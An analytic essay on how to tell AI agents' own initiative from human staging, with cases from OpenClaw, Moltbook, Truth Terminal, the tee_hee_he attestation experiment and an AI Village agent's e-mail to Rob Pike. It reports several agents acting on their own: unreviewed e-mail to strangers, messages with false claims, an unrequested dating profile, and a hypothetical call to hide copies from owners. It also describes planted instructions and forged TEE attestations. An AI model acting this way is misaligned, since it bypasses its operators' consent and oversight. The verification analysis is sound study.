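# Telling AI agents' own initiative from human staging in viral episodes

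## What it means for an AI agent to act on its own

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can send e-mail, publish posts or run code as well as answer questions. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and can send it instructions. Since 2024, several episodes in which agents seemed to act without their operators have spread widely online. They include a thank-you e-mail, talk of a new religion on a forum for agents, and a published attack on a software maintainer. People had written or prompted some of these episodes, and a few of those people had something to sell. Others were real, but commentators dismissed them as stunts.

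An agent shows initiative when it chooses an act that no person asked for, dictated or approved in advance. In puppeteering, a person writes, dictates or directs an act and then presents it as the agent's own. Neither term depends on whether agents are conscious. Here, an agent "chooses" an act when the model's output, rather than a person's instruction, determines that the act will happen.

### How a personal agent runs

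Many of the agents in the 2026 episodes ran on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the operator's computer or a rented server, works with models from several companies, and takes messages through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp.

A run starts when a message arrives. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* divides the run into context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming of the output and persistence (saving the record). The most important stage here is context assembly, in which the program gathers the text the model will see: OpenClaw's base instructions, descriptions of the installed skills (add-on instructions for particular tasks), files from the agent's folder and the conversation so far. The model has no other access to its past, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal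 AI Agent with OpenClaw* points out. The model then either replies in text or outputs a structured request to use a tool. The program carries out that request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model gives a final reply.

The persona file in the folder, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character. The agent reads it at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group at Northeastern University that ran several such agents. An operator who writes nothing still gets a persona from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The template encourages the agent to have opinions and invites it to revise the file as long as it tells the user. OpenClaw also publishes a prompt that operators can paste in to have the agent rewrite its SOUL.md with stronger opinions. A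 persona file can therefore have three authors: the project, the operator and the model. The philosopher Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, adds a fourth, an attacker who plants instructions in something the agent reads to get it to edit the file.

OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default set of working rules, provides for memory kept in files: daily notes, a USER.md file of the user's preferences and a MEMORY.md file of lasting facts and decisions. After a restart, the agent retains only what was saved in a file. Saved text can affect what the agent does long afterwards, so a remark that an operator made in March may shape a post in May with no new message in between.

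Such an agent looks alive because it acts when nobody is talking to it. The usual mechanism is the heartbeat, a timer that by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes (every hour with some Anthropic log-ins). According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, as it stood in May 2026, the program then sends the model a fixed text in the place where a user's message would go. The default text tells the agent to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly and reply with a code word if nothing needs attention. If the checklist is missing, the run goes ahead anyway and the model decides what to do. Operators can replace the fixed text, and they can also trigger a heartbeat by hand at any time, with any instruction. The ordinary chat window hides heartbeat prompts, although the stored transcript can still contain them.

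Besides the heartbeat, OpenClaw's *Automation* lists scheduled jobs with their own instructions, webhooks that let an outside service start a run, and "standing orders", which give the agent permanent authority over some area of work and are included in every session. An agent that "woke up by itself and did this" may therefore have been following detailed written orders to do it.

### Why the account proves little

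An agent needs an account to post anywhere, and on most services that means an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. Moltbook, the forum for agents that opened in January 2026, issued every agent a key at registration, along with a link that a human could use to claim the agent. A copy of Moltbook's instructions remains on Playbooks, a site that lists agent skills. The server checks the key but cannot determine what produced the text sent with it.

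The operator can read the agent's key, so they can write a post by hand and send it with a one-line command, and the forum will show it under the agent's name. Anybody who steals the key can do the same. The security company Wiz found the keys of all registered agents in an exposed database, and noted in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI at all. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli, who did the work at Wiz, could have posed as any agent on the platform. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the key as in effect an agent's proof of identity. That is accurate, but a post sent with the key shows only that the sender had the key.

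The model may not have written a post even if the post passed through the agent's own software. In OpenClaw, one type of plugin can intercept a turn before it reaches the model and return its own reply. Another can alter tool results before the program writes them to the transcript. These features have ordinary uses, but because of them, a log held by the operator is good evidence only if the operator is honest or someone else also has a copy.

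### Five questions in place of one

"Was it autonomous?" runs together at least five questions, and the answers can differ for a single post.

1. Who wrote the words?
2. Who chose the act, that is, settled that this would be posted or sent at all?
3. Who set the goal or the persona behind it?
4. Who approved it before it went out?
5. Who selected it for the public to see?

An agent shows initiative in deciding to act, not in writing the text. If an operator orders a post and the model writes every word, the post shows writing skill but no initiative. An agent can also surprise everyone by deciding to e-mail a stranger, even when a person wrote its whole persona file. Arguments about viral posts still tend to focus on the wording, perhaps because that is what a screenshot shows.

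An operator can approve an agent's post to different degrees. OpenClaw's default rules let the agent freely send anything the user asked for, including posts, but require it to ask before taking public actions the user did not request. If an operator keeps that rule and then finds a post they did not request, the agent broke an instruction. An operator who deleted the rule gave blanket permission, which is a weaker form of approval than approving the specific post. An operator who sees a post afterwards and leaves it up did not approve it in advance but shares responsibility for the post's effects from then on.

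Selection is the easiest of the five to forget. A thousand agents on the default timer wake 48,000 times a day in total. If one waking in 48,000 leads to something that reads like a threat, there will be about one such item a day, and somebody will share it. Even if the agent produced the item entirely on its own, it can give a false idea of how agents usually behave.

### From typed text to an act nobody asked for

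Between full puppeteering and full initiative lie several arrangements that turn up again and again.

| Human involvement | What people supply | What is left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A person types the text and posts it with the agent's key | Everything | Nothing; the model need not even run |
| Dictated post | The message and the order to publish it | Phrasing, at most |
| Suggested topic | The order to post and the subject | The argument and the words |
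| Provocative persona file | A character inclined to bold or hostile acts | The occasion, the subject and the words |
| Platform scaffolding | A site's standing suggestion to post, often with themes | Whether to follow it, what to add, the words |
| Act nobody asked for | A model, tools and access | The act itself and everything in it |

The order is rough. A persona file that asks for wit steers an agent less than a platform text that proposes a subject, but a file that urges the agent to fight back may steer it much more. That question arises with the persona file of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the software maintainer. Some cases fall between the rows. Lewis quotes a new agent on Moltbook which reported that its owner had told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone. The agent's own post is the only evidence for this, but if it is true, the owner chose to have the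 agent post and left the subject open.

Scaffolding, the least familiar entry in the table, consists of instructions that come from a platform or framework rather than from the operator. The programmer Simon Willison describes a clear example in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026). The site's skill file had each agent add an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md, telling it to fetch a page from moltbook.com at intervals of four hours or more and follow whatever instructions were there. The operator sent one message with a link. After that, the site's owner could change what every subscribed agent did by editing one page. The resulting posts can look spontaneous to the operator, who did not ask for them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) accordingly separates content that follows the platform's suggestions from posts that an owner prompted.

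Agent frameworks also shape what agents write. According to Lewis, Moltbook's instructions suggested everyday topics, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day, and did not specifically encourage reflection. OpenClaw's default files did encourage it. A post in which an agent wonders who it is becoming may be partly the result of a persona template that contains nearly those words.

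### The counterfactual test

One way to weigh any of these inputs is to ask whether the act would have happened without it. An operator's message explains little about a post the agent would have made anyway. If the agent would not have posted without the message, the post is to that extent the operator's.

The test needs care on two points. The input has to be a particular one, since no agent would post anything if nobody had installed it. The act needs a definition as well: "this exact post" almost never survives a change to the context, while "some post about consciousness" often does. And because models pick their words partly at random, the honest form of the answer is a difference between two probabilities,

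P(act | input present) − P(act | input absent).

Suppose an investigator reruns an agent from the same starting point, a hundred times with a certain line in the persona file and a hundred times without it. If the agent publishes an insult in 60 of the runs with the line and 3 of the runs without it, the line accounts for most of what happened. If the counts are 60 and 55, it accounts for very little. This test can mislead when two inputs would each be enough to produce the same post, as the persona file and the platform's suggestions might be. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a careless investigator would conclude that neither mattered. The investigator has to remove both at once to see their effect.

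Reruns of this kind require the agent's files, its transcript, the same model version, and the web pages as they were when the agent read them. Outsiders seldom have any of these, so in most public cases people estimate the answer from weaker clues such as posting times, writing speed and the operator's testimony.

### Is it all puppetry?

Some observers see no point in trying to tell agents' initiative from human staging, because they think agents never act on their own. In *On Moltbook*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review passage that calls even bot-written posts "more puppetry than autonomy". The passage quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction." People create and verify the accounts and write the prompts, and on this view agents do only what they are prompted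 to do.

This view is a useful corrective to screenshots that leave the operator out, and it keeps responsibility with someone who can bear it. But "prompted" can mean either that a prompt started the run or that a prompt asked for the act. Every OpenClaw run does begin with a prompt, since even the heartbeat arrives as a user's message, but the prompt doesn't necessarily ask for everything the agent then does. An instruction to see whether anything needs attention leaves open what the agent will find and what it will do about it, so "explicit direction" is the wrong description of such an instruction.

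The more serious problem is that the definition leaves no room for an agent that does what its operator did not want. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, said he had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. He later discovered that, without being directed to, it had made him a profile on an experimental dating site and was screening matches. Luo's word is the main evidence, and his broad instruction clearly helped. But if installing the agent is enough to make this puppetry, then an agent that deletes its operator's files against orders is also a puppet. Nothing could then count as an agent acting on its own, so the definition cannot help measure how often agents exceed their instructions.

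Lewis reaches a similar position from studying agents' writing, arguing that what an agent does with its own files and situation can be examined without assuming that humans had no part in its origin. Li traces most of Moltbook's famous posts to human influence but still writes that dismissing the site as pure fabrication "misses something important". Showing that any particular post came from an agent's own initiative still requires evidence about that post.

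### One post, five answers

In an invented example, Dana runs an OpenClaw agent called Quill. Dana has written in the persona file that Quill holds strong views on how people treat AI systems and never hedges. Dana has also deleted the default rule about asking before acting publicly and installed Moltbook's skill. At 3:10 one night, while Dana sleeps, a heartbeat fires. Quill fetches the site's instructions, reads a thread in which agents complain of losing their memory files, and posts: "Every agent should keep a copy of itself where its owner cannot delete it." In the morning Dana finds this among sixty duller posts from the same month and shares a screenshot captioned "I never told it to say this", which two million people see.

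The model wrote the words, so the caption is true in that limited sense. The choice of what to post had several sources. Moltbook's scaffolding gave Quill an occasion to post, the thread supplied the subject, Dana set the persona, and the model came up with the call for hidden copies. Nobody approved the post, but Dana had removed the rule that would have made Quill ask first. Dana then picked this post out of sixty-one and showed it to an audience that never saw the other sixty.

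Quill would not have posted at all without the skill. Reruns could test whether Dana's line about strong views mattered. If Quill makes the same demand about as often with the default persona, the line had little effect. If the demand disappears, Dana's file is a large part of the explanation, even though Dana never asked for anything like it. Without the screenshot, the post would still exist, but almost nobody would have heard of it. It seems fair to say that Quill showed some initiative in what it demanded, although people had provided the occasion and the character.

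Dana could have produced the same post in two other ways. Dana could have been awake at 3:09 and triggered a heartbeat by hand, with the instruction to write something unsettling about agents hiding copies from their owners. Or Dana could have typed the sentence and sent it with Quill's key, without running the model. On Moltbook all three posts would look identical, down to the minute. Someone with the transcript could tell them apart, because the site's instructions come before the post in the original case, Dana's order comes before it in the second, and in the third there is no run to record. But the transcript is on Dana's computer, where Dana can edit it.

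## Truth Terminal, its token, and an experiment in locking the operator out (2024)

Truth Terminal, an account on X that began posting in June 2024, is an early case of an agent whose operator could post in its name while a great deal of money was at stake. Its operator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to Helm, who covered the story for The Information. The account posted crude jokes, thoughts about its own existence and teachings from an invented religion. In October 2024 a stranger turned one of its jokes into a memecoin, a crypto token with no practical use whose price depends on attention. The coin's paper value later passed a billion dollars, and some people called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

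### Where the model got its obsessions

The material came from an earlier project. In March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talking to each other endlessly and published the conversations on a website, Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the models invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. According to *Truth Terminal*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructs the events by date, Ayrey then picked out the goatse conversations and wrote a paper about AI-made religions with help from another copy of Claude. After that he fine-tuned an existing open model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, by training it further on text of his own.

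Accounts of the training text differ. The reconstruction describes roughly 500 of the strangest conversations plus the paper. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey puts it at maybe 500 megabytes. A profile in Solana's *Slop World* (2025) adds that Ayrey had wanted a copy of himself but made a coding error, so most of the training text came from moments when he had said something Claude refused to go along with. In all of these accounts, the model's favourite subjects came from Ayrey's experiments, although the error means that he did not deliberately design its character.

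Truth Terminal posted for three weeks before it first mentioned goatse, on 8 July. The reconstruction therefore likens it to a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Ordinary training and prompting explain the mention just as well. Ayrey had trained the model on a paper about the goatse religion, and three hours before the mention a user had sent it a question containing the words "deep shitposts".

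### How posts reached X

The model wrote commands in a simulated computer terminal, including one that published a post. In one example from the reconstruction, the terminal text includes a reminder to always return to Twitter and describes the posting command as the model's best friend. Posting in itself was therefore something the model was instructed to do.

It is harder to settle how much of the bot's output Ayrey handled. According to the reconstruction, the model posted autonomously from 17 June. But International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that in July Ayrey said the tweets were the bot's own and that he filtered them before posting "to check for isms and infohazards". Daily Dot wrote that people were questioning how autonomous the project was and that Ayrey, by his own account, had the log-ins for the bot's X account. He told CIP that the model produces several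 continuations, he picks out the promising parts, and the model continues from there. In the profile that Solana published, he mentions things he does not let Truth Terminal tweet.

Ayrey's statements deserve some weight because someone who wanted to exaggerate the bot's independence would have left out the filter and the branches. His statements also show how far a person can steer a text without typing any of it. With four branches at each of five steps, an operator reads 20 short passages and arrives at one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible texts, all written entirely by the model.

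### The grant and the coin

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was an early follower of the account. After Ayrey posted a picture of the model's stated plans for $5 million, Andreessen wrote "FREE Truth Terminal" on 8 July and began negotiating with it in public. The model's replies included requests for money for hardware, further tuning and "financial security", and mentioned plans for a token. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. The receiving wallet was Truth Terminal's according to International Business Times and Ayrey's according to the reconstruction, but the difference may not matter in practice.

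The coin came three months later. According to the reconstruction, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species, "Goatseus Maximus", at 10:11 p.m. on 10 October. At 11:17 p.m. a crypto enthusiast showed it a newly made token of that name, GOAT. At 1:16 a.m. Ayrey asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. Twelve minutes later it replied that it endorsed the coin, and the price rose sharply.

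Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". Ayrey's question makes that doubtful. The model might have endorsed GOAT anyway, since another user had already told it about the coin and it had talked about tokens since July. Nobody has published reruns that would settle the point. Either way, the endorsement was not unprompted, because it answered a direct question from the operator.

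In these accounts, a crypto fan or trader, not Ayrey, issued GOAT on pump.fun, a site where people launch memecoins. Ayrey said at the time that he was "not a crypto person at all". It is less clear who profited. GOAT's total value reached about $1.3 billion, but that is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and nobody could have sold them all at that price. Early buyers who sold presumably made the most, but the accounts do not name them. Truth Terminal's wallet held more than $500,000 within about a week and later over $1 million, some of it in coins donated by strangers. The profile's writer is only "pretty sure" that Ayrey personally became a millionaire. A hacker also got into Ayrey's accounts and, according to Ayrey, gambled the proceeds away in online casinos.

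### Truth Terminal and the five questions

On the evidence so far, the model wrote the words. Ayrey's training text, including its error, set the persona. The decision to post came from his set-up, which kept sending the model back to Twitter, and from Ayrey himself whenever he approved a post. He was approving posts in July 2024, but it is unclear how long he continued or how strict he was. People selected from the output at least twice, first when Ayrey picked branches and again when followers and reporters shared the funniest results.

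Truth Terminal still showed some initiative in its choice of subject. No one has shown that anybody asked it for a post about Goatseus Maximus, and the traders' response seems to have surprised Ayrey. This finding is modest compared with the claims people have made about the case. The reconstruction presents it as a warning shot, a demonstration that an AI can manipulate markets while pursuing its goals. Truth Terminal's posts did affect markets. On 21 October it briefly endorsed another coin, Russell, which rose 30% within hours. But buyers were responding to the account, and they would have bought just as eagerly if Ayrey had typed the post himself. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a model does when people leave it alone, though it is good evidence about how buyers behave.

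The same caution applies to Truth Terminal's stated goals. Ayrey had trained the model on AIs talking about themselves, and it listed the goals in a message asking for advice on what to do with its new money and followers. Daily Dot quoted the message, which put "recursive self improvement" first and more computing power second, ahead of fart jokes and planting forests. Without that context, the first two goals look like an AI seeking power.

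### Why a token rewards apparent independence

A memecoin's issuers and first buyers get it for almost nothing. Suppose somebody buys 1% of a new coin for $500, when the whole supply is worth $50,000. If a startling post attracts enough buyers to raise the total to $50 million, that holding is worth $500,000 on paper. An agent that seems to act by itself is a better story than a man with a text generator, and every holder gains when the public believes it. Holders can encourage that belief without forging anything, by sharing the strangest post and not mentioning the operator.

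The money can also reach an operator who never wanted a coin. Scammers and fans made thousands of coins in Truth Terminal's honour and sent some of them to its wallet, hoping that a mention would push up the price. This worked for Fartcoin, which reached a total value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. Once the first donation arrives, the operator has a stake in the agent's fame, and strangers have a reason to steer what it writes. Truth Terminal once tweeted about a token because an account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to limit its interactions with crypto accounts.

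*VET Your Agent*, a paper from Oxford (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), reports that some developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain and that others allegedly altered outputs to advertise tokens. Its sources for these claims are posts on X, so the individual accusations are not well established, but nothing in the usual set-up would have prevented either practice.

A token gives people a motive to stage posts, but it does not show that anyone staged a particular one. The goatse posts began in July and GOAT appeared in October, so profit from GOAT cannot explain how the religion started, though hopes of a grant or a future token might have encouraged it. After 11 October, money could have motivated any post on the account. The same comparison of dates is worth making for the MOLT coin that traders attached to Moltbook and the RATHBUN coin that followed the attack on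 a software maintainer.

### An account that nobody else could use

At the end of October 2024, a small team from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a research group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, tried to lock an agent's operator out completely. The agent posted on X as tee_hee_he. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* names Truth Terminal as the kind of agent to improve on. Truth Terminal's operator may have relayed its output faithfully, but nobody else could check, because he could also post, edit and delete. The team called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside.

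Their solution relied on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that runs a program in encrypted memory. This should prevent even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. The team used Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine.

1. The team gave the program in the TEE the address and password of an e-mail account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, generated a new password and switched the account to it. The team never saw the new password.
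2. The program opened a browser inside the TEE, logged in to X and set a new password there too. It moved the account to the e-mail address from step 1 and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It obtained an access token, which let it read and post without the browser.
4. The chip produced an attestation, a signed statement about which program was running, with the name of the X account included.
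5. The program posted every 30 minutes.
6. Seven days after launch the program printed the passwords to a log, and the team could take the account back.

Each removal in step 2 eliminated a way to regain access. A phone number would have allowed a password reset, and a session left open on somebody's laptop would have given access without a password. The program also generated an Ethereum wallet's private key inside the TEE and never sent it out.

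Outsiders check the attestation. It contained a hash of the virtual machine, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It also contained a field that the program filled with the account name, the state of the hardware, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel. A sceptic could download the published code, build it, compute the fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation. Since the code requested the attestation only after changing the password, a genuine attestation with that account name meant that the handover had taken place. The write-up made this check harder than necessary because, although it links to the code and to a measurement, it still has "TODO" where it should say where to find the attestation, the packaged program and the virtual machine image.

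### What the proof covers

If the chip and the code were sound, for seven days nobody on the team could type a post and publish it as tee_hee_he. Ayrey could offer no comparable proof for Truth Terminal. The tee_hee_he proof is less useful for answering other questions about a post.

| Question | What the attestation supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the words? | No team member posted through the account | Whether the outside service that ran the model returned its real output |
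| Who chose the act? | The program sent each post | The team's timer called for a post every half hour |
| Who set the goal or persona? | Which instructions ran, if they were part of the fingerprinted software | Who wrote them, and after how many attempts |
| Who approved it? | The team could not hold back a single post | The team could switch the machine off |
| Who selected it? | Nothing | Which posts people shared, and whether other agents ran unseen |

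The outside service was OpenRouter, which forwards requests to language models. The agent's memory and main loop ran inside the TEE, but the model did not, and Nous Research disclosed that the design relied on OpenRouter to run the queries faithfully.

A bigger gap is that attestation doesn't rule out rehearsal. A team could run the same program a hundred times in private, adjust the prompt until the posts sounded eerie enough, and then start the attested run with every signature valid. The team could even load the program with 336 posts written by a person, enough for one every half hour for a week. The attestation would correctly show that nobody interfered with the program, and only someone who read the code would find out that no model was involved. There is no sign that the tee_hee_he team did either.

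Nous Research nonetheless concluded that an AI without such an attestation is "just a sophisticated puppet". This conflates control of an account with initiative. The program with 336 stored posts has exclusive control of its account but no initiative. An ordinary agent may do something nobody asked for while its operator is asleep, even though the operator could have logged in at any moment. Attestation is useful because it rules out one way of faking unprompted action, but it does not define agency.

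Grigor and colleagues, who call the experiment "limited in scope", similarly distinguish authenticating an output from what they call host-independent autonomy. Authenticating an output means showing that it came from the declared agent. Host-independent autonomy also requires that whoever runs the machine cannot covertly influence the agent's decisions. A dishonest host can delay outputs, withhold some or present old ones as new, even when every output the public sees is authentic. Their own system authenticates outputs but leaves host-independent autonomy to future work.

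The experiment also avoided one obvious source of distortion. Its write-up states in capital letters that the agent had no connection with any token.

### What became of the approach

Crypto developers quickly adopted the hardware but still gave their agents tokens. *Web3 x AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, describes how developers connected Eliza, a popular framework for crypto agents, to TEE machines from the company Phala. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment by Phala's Marvin Tong in which an agent could "give birth" to two new agents once its token reached a total value of $500,000. Token holders voted on what the offspring would be like, so however well the chips protected the agents, people with money at stake chose their personas, and the agents that drew the most buyers were the ones that multiplied.

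In September and October 2025, several groups published attacks on TEEs that require physical access to the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that hobbyists could carry out their attack with equipment costing under $1,000. From a fully up-to-date Intel system, they extracted the key that signs attestations, which let them produce valid-looking attestations for programs that no TEE was protecting. The attack undermined every application that relied on dstack, the framework on which tee_hee_he had run. Nobody has suggested that the tee_hee_he team forged anything, and the attack appeared a year after the experiment ended. But a similar attestation today would not convince a careful reader if the operator had physical access to the machine.

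Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's existing position that physical attacks are outside what its product protects against. A software update cannot fix the memory encryption, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for robust new hardware as unrealistic. Phala (2025), the maker of dstack, told customers that its own cloud was safe but conceded that attestation alone does not prove where a program runs.

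The response has been to add proof of location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: isolation of the program, measurement of the software, and custody of the machine. Chip makers supply the first two. For the third, someone has to vouch that the chip is in a guarded building, and in practice that is a large cloud company. Amazon already does this by signing the attestations for its Nitro system itself, while Google had no such signature for its Intel machines at the time of writing. The public therefore has to trust Amazon or Google instead of the agent's operator. This is a good exchange for a viral post, because Amazon has little to gain from faking one account's jokes, while the operator may own the coin.

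Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied attestation to OpenClaw by running agents in a Nitro enclave together with a guardrail, a published program that screens what the agent receives and sends. In their tests, the attestation check caught all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code and all 100 attempts to change a response afterwards. Responses took about 34% longer, and the server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. They warn that this proves only that the guardrail ran, not that the agent is safe. The design also deliberately keeps the developer's agent private, including its system prompt, so a reader could verify the guardrail and still not know whether the operator had ordered the post.

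Grigor and colleagues address the gap that tee_hee_he left at OpenRouter. In their method, an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent's machine and the company that runs the model. The notary cannot read the traffic, but it signs a commitment to it, so the operator can later prove that the company returned a given text in response to a given request. Notarized calls usually took less than three times as long as normal ones. Their trading agent needed 5.8 seconds for each proven decision, which is fast enough for an agent that posts twice an hour. Here too, the operator can hide parts of the exchange, including the prompt.

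Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, uses no special hardware. He derives a neural network's weights from the agent's secret key, and a blockchain checks the match at every step so that nobody can substitute another network undetected. The network has 416 weights, compared with 70 billion in Truth Terminal's model, and the operator can still halt or seize the agent.

Few agents that the public encounters come with any of these proofs. Grigor and colleagues compared seven platforms for "autonomous" agents in late 2025. Four left execution entirely under the operator's control, and the other three offered at most partial protection.

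## The AI Village thank-you e-mail and what public logs showed (December 2025)

An operator can also let outsiders check an agent by publishing its log, which takes no special hardware. The US non-profit Sage does this in AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025. Sage gives each agent a computer and gives the group a shared chat and a goal. The agents run on models from several companies, and anyone can watch them on the website or replay earlier days. On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited thank-you e-mail to the programmer Rob Pike. By the next day, an outsider had used the logs to work out how the agent came to send it.

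Pike co-created the programming language Go and UTF-8, the usual way of encoding text on the internet. The e-mail praised both, his other software and his books, and thanked him for showing the value of simplicity. Pike posted it on Bluesky with a furious message accusing the AI industry of "blowing up society" while taking the time to have its "vile machines" thank him.

### Stunt or runaway machine

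The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", so some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. On Hacker News, one commenter called the e-mail a marketing gimmick that used its recipients' fame. Another asked what someone is thinking when they have an AI write a thank-you letter, assuming that a person had wanted to thank Pike. Others went to the opposite extreme, and one wrote that the e-mail had "basically zero human involvement".

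Pike's post could not settle this, because an e-mail that a publicist ordered would have looked the same. The evidence came from Willison (2025), *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Willison could not easily find the e-mail in the site's replay pages, but he noticed that they loaded what looked like full transcripts into his browser. He saved everything that one page loaded, then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search the files for Pike's name and put the relevant entries in order. He also published his download command so that readers could repeat the process.

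### What the organisers asked for

Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, set the goal on 22 December in a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a page on Sage's own site. He asked the ten agents to spend the week being kind to a variety of people, as often and as impressively as they could, and advised them to pursue different ideas in parallel. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

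The message does not mention e-mail, thank-you notes or programmers. One Hacker News commenter wrote that the organisers had told the agents to send e-mails and verify their delivery, but nothing in the message supports this. AI Digest's summary of the week credits the agents themselves with the verification routine, which they called "Law M". But Sage had given every agent a Google account with Gmail, so e-mail was an easy choice.

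Within minutes the agents had divided up the work. Opus would write to maintainers of open-source software, Claude Haiku would thank people in the AI community, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on the code-hosting site GitHub. Opus wrote first to the maintainer of core-js, a widely used JavaScript library, and had sent eleven e-mails by the end of the day. By Christmas it had moved on to famous programming language designers. It wrote to Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14 a.m. Pacific time and to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28. Pike was third that day. The agent wrote in its note that it chose him because he was "a legendary figure" who had worked on Go, Plan 9, UTF-8 and Unix.

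### Six minutes on Christmas morning

AI Village agents run in the same kind of loop as OpenClaw's, but most of them work from screenshots and take one action at a time, such as clicking or typing, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. Opus worked on Pike's e-mail in several short sessions and reported its progress after each.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | It had found Pike's address and typed it in, but the session ended before it could add a subject or text |
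| 18:39:29 | It had typed the subject line |
| 18:42:26 | It had typed six paragraphs but not sent them |
| 18:43:34 | It had sent the e-mail, and the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59 |

Opus got Pike's e-mail address from GitHub. Each commit, or recorded change to a program, normally includes its author's e-mail address, even if the author's profile hides it. Adding ".patch" to a commit's web address displays the change as plain text, including the e-mail address. Opus did this with one of Pike's commits to Go. According to AI Digest, Opus had discovered this method the day before.

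Nobody at Sage approved the e-mail, and the set-up did not require anyone to. The report that it had been sent came 68 seconds after the report that the text was ready. Willison's main complaint was that Sage let agents write to strangers "without any human review". In a reply that he quotes, Binksmith did not dispute this and wrote that the team had not "really grappled with" the agents' e-mailing until then.

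### How far the log can be trusted

The entries in the table are the agent's own account, which can be wrong. In the notes to its *AI Village dataset*, a later release of the full records, AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's narration as a claim and check it against the screenshots. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a day that the agents spent searching for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents pointed to their logs, but the logs showed only that they had searched for it.

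Pike's copy of the e-mail provides an outside check. It has the same subject line, and his inbox shows that it arrived at 5:43 a.m., which is 18:43 UTC if his time zone was eleven hours ahead, as Sydney's is in December. The agent's counts are also consistent. Its end-of-day status note, which a Hacker News commenter copied, lists 17 acts and 73 sent e-mails, both 14 higher than the counts it had reported after writing to Pike.

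AI Digest's summary of the week is less reliable than the time-stamped entries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it, and the page carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. It places a one-word complaint from van Rossum, "Stop", at 18:10 on Christmas Day, 18 minutes before Opus's e-mail to him. But it also quotes an agent saying that the complaint "validates Adam's new policy", which Binksmith introduced on 26 December. The agents therefore probably read the complaint on the 26th, which would make the summary's order of events wrong.

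It is harder to prove that no hidden instruction led to the e-mail. Sage hosts the logs and could in principle alter them, though anyone who had watched live or saved a copy could contradict it. The dataset also omits the models' exact prompts, which Sage says it may release separately to vetted researchers, so outsiders cannot fully rule out a standing instruction in them that encouraged e-mail. Nothing suggests that there was one, and it would not explain the choice of Pike. Even so, the open log is better evidence than Ayrey's descriptions of how he ran Truth Terminal, or than logs that outsiders may examine only on a company's terms, as happened after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

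### An open goal and a chosen act

On this evidence, Sage set the goal and the agent decided how to pursue it. The agent chose Pike, wrote the e-mail and sent it without human approval. The public saw it because Pike shared it. AI Digest had counted 157 "verified acts" by Christmas Day, and the best-known e-mail of the week had drawn an exceptionally angry response.

The goal was clearly necessary, since Opus would hardly have thanked programmers at Christmas if Binksmith had set another chess tournament. But it did not determine what the agents would do. Gemini 3 Pro received the same message and planned to fix bugs. Earlier goals unrelated to gratitude had also led to bulk e-mail. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published on 21 November, four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 e-mails in two weeks to charities and game journalists while working to reduce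 poverty and create a popular puzzle game. Most contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven e-mails each, and OpenAI's o3 sent none.

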